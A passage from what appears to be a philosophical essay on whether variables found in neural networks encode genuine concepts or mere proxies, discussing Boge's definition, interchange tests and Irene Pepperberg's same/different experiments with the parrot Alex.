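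We also can't tell a proxy from a concept without deciding how much a concept has to make possible. The child who can't yet add negative numbers fails at a task that an adult's concept of addition makes possible. We could say that the child has only a proxy for addition, or has the concept but hasn't mastered it. Boge's definition doesn't settle which description is right, so it leaves us with the same question as conceptual role theories.

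An interchange test gives evidence for only half of the definition of a proxy. If the variable passes, we have reason to think it plays the concept's causal role in the tested tasks. To show that it is merely a proxy, we would also have to find a task where it doesn't play that role.

Boge describes a good model for such a test, the psychologist Irene Pepperberg's work with a parrot called Alex. She asked Alex whether objects were the same or different in particular respects, such as colour or shape, and included objects and colours that were new to the test. Researchers could train a network on similar questions and check whether the variable they found for shapes also encodes the answer to questions about colour.
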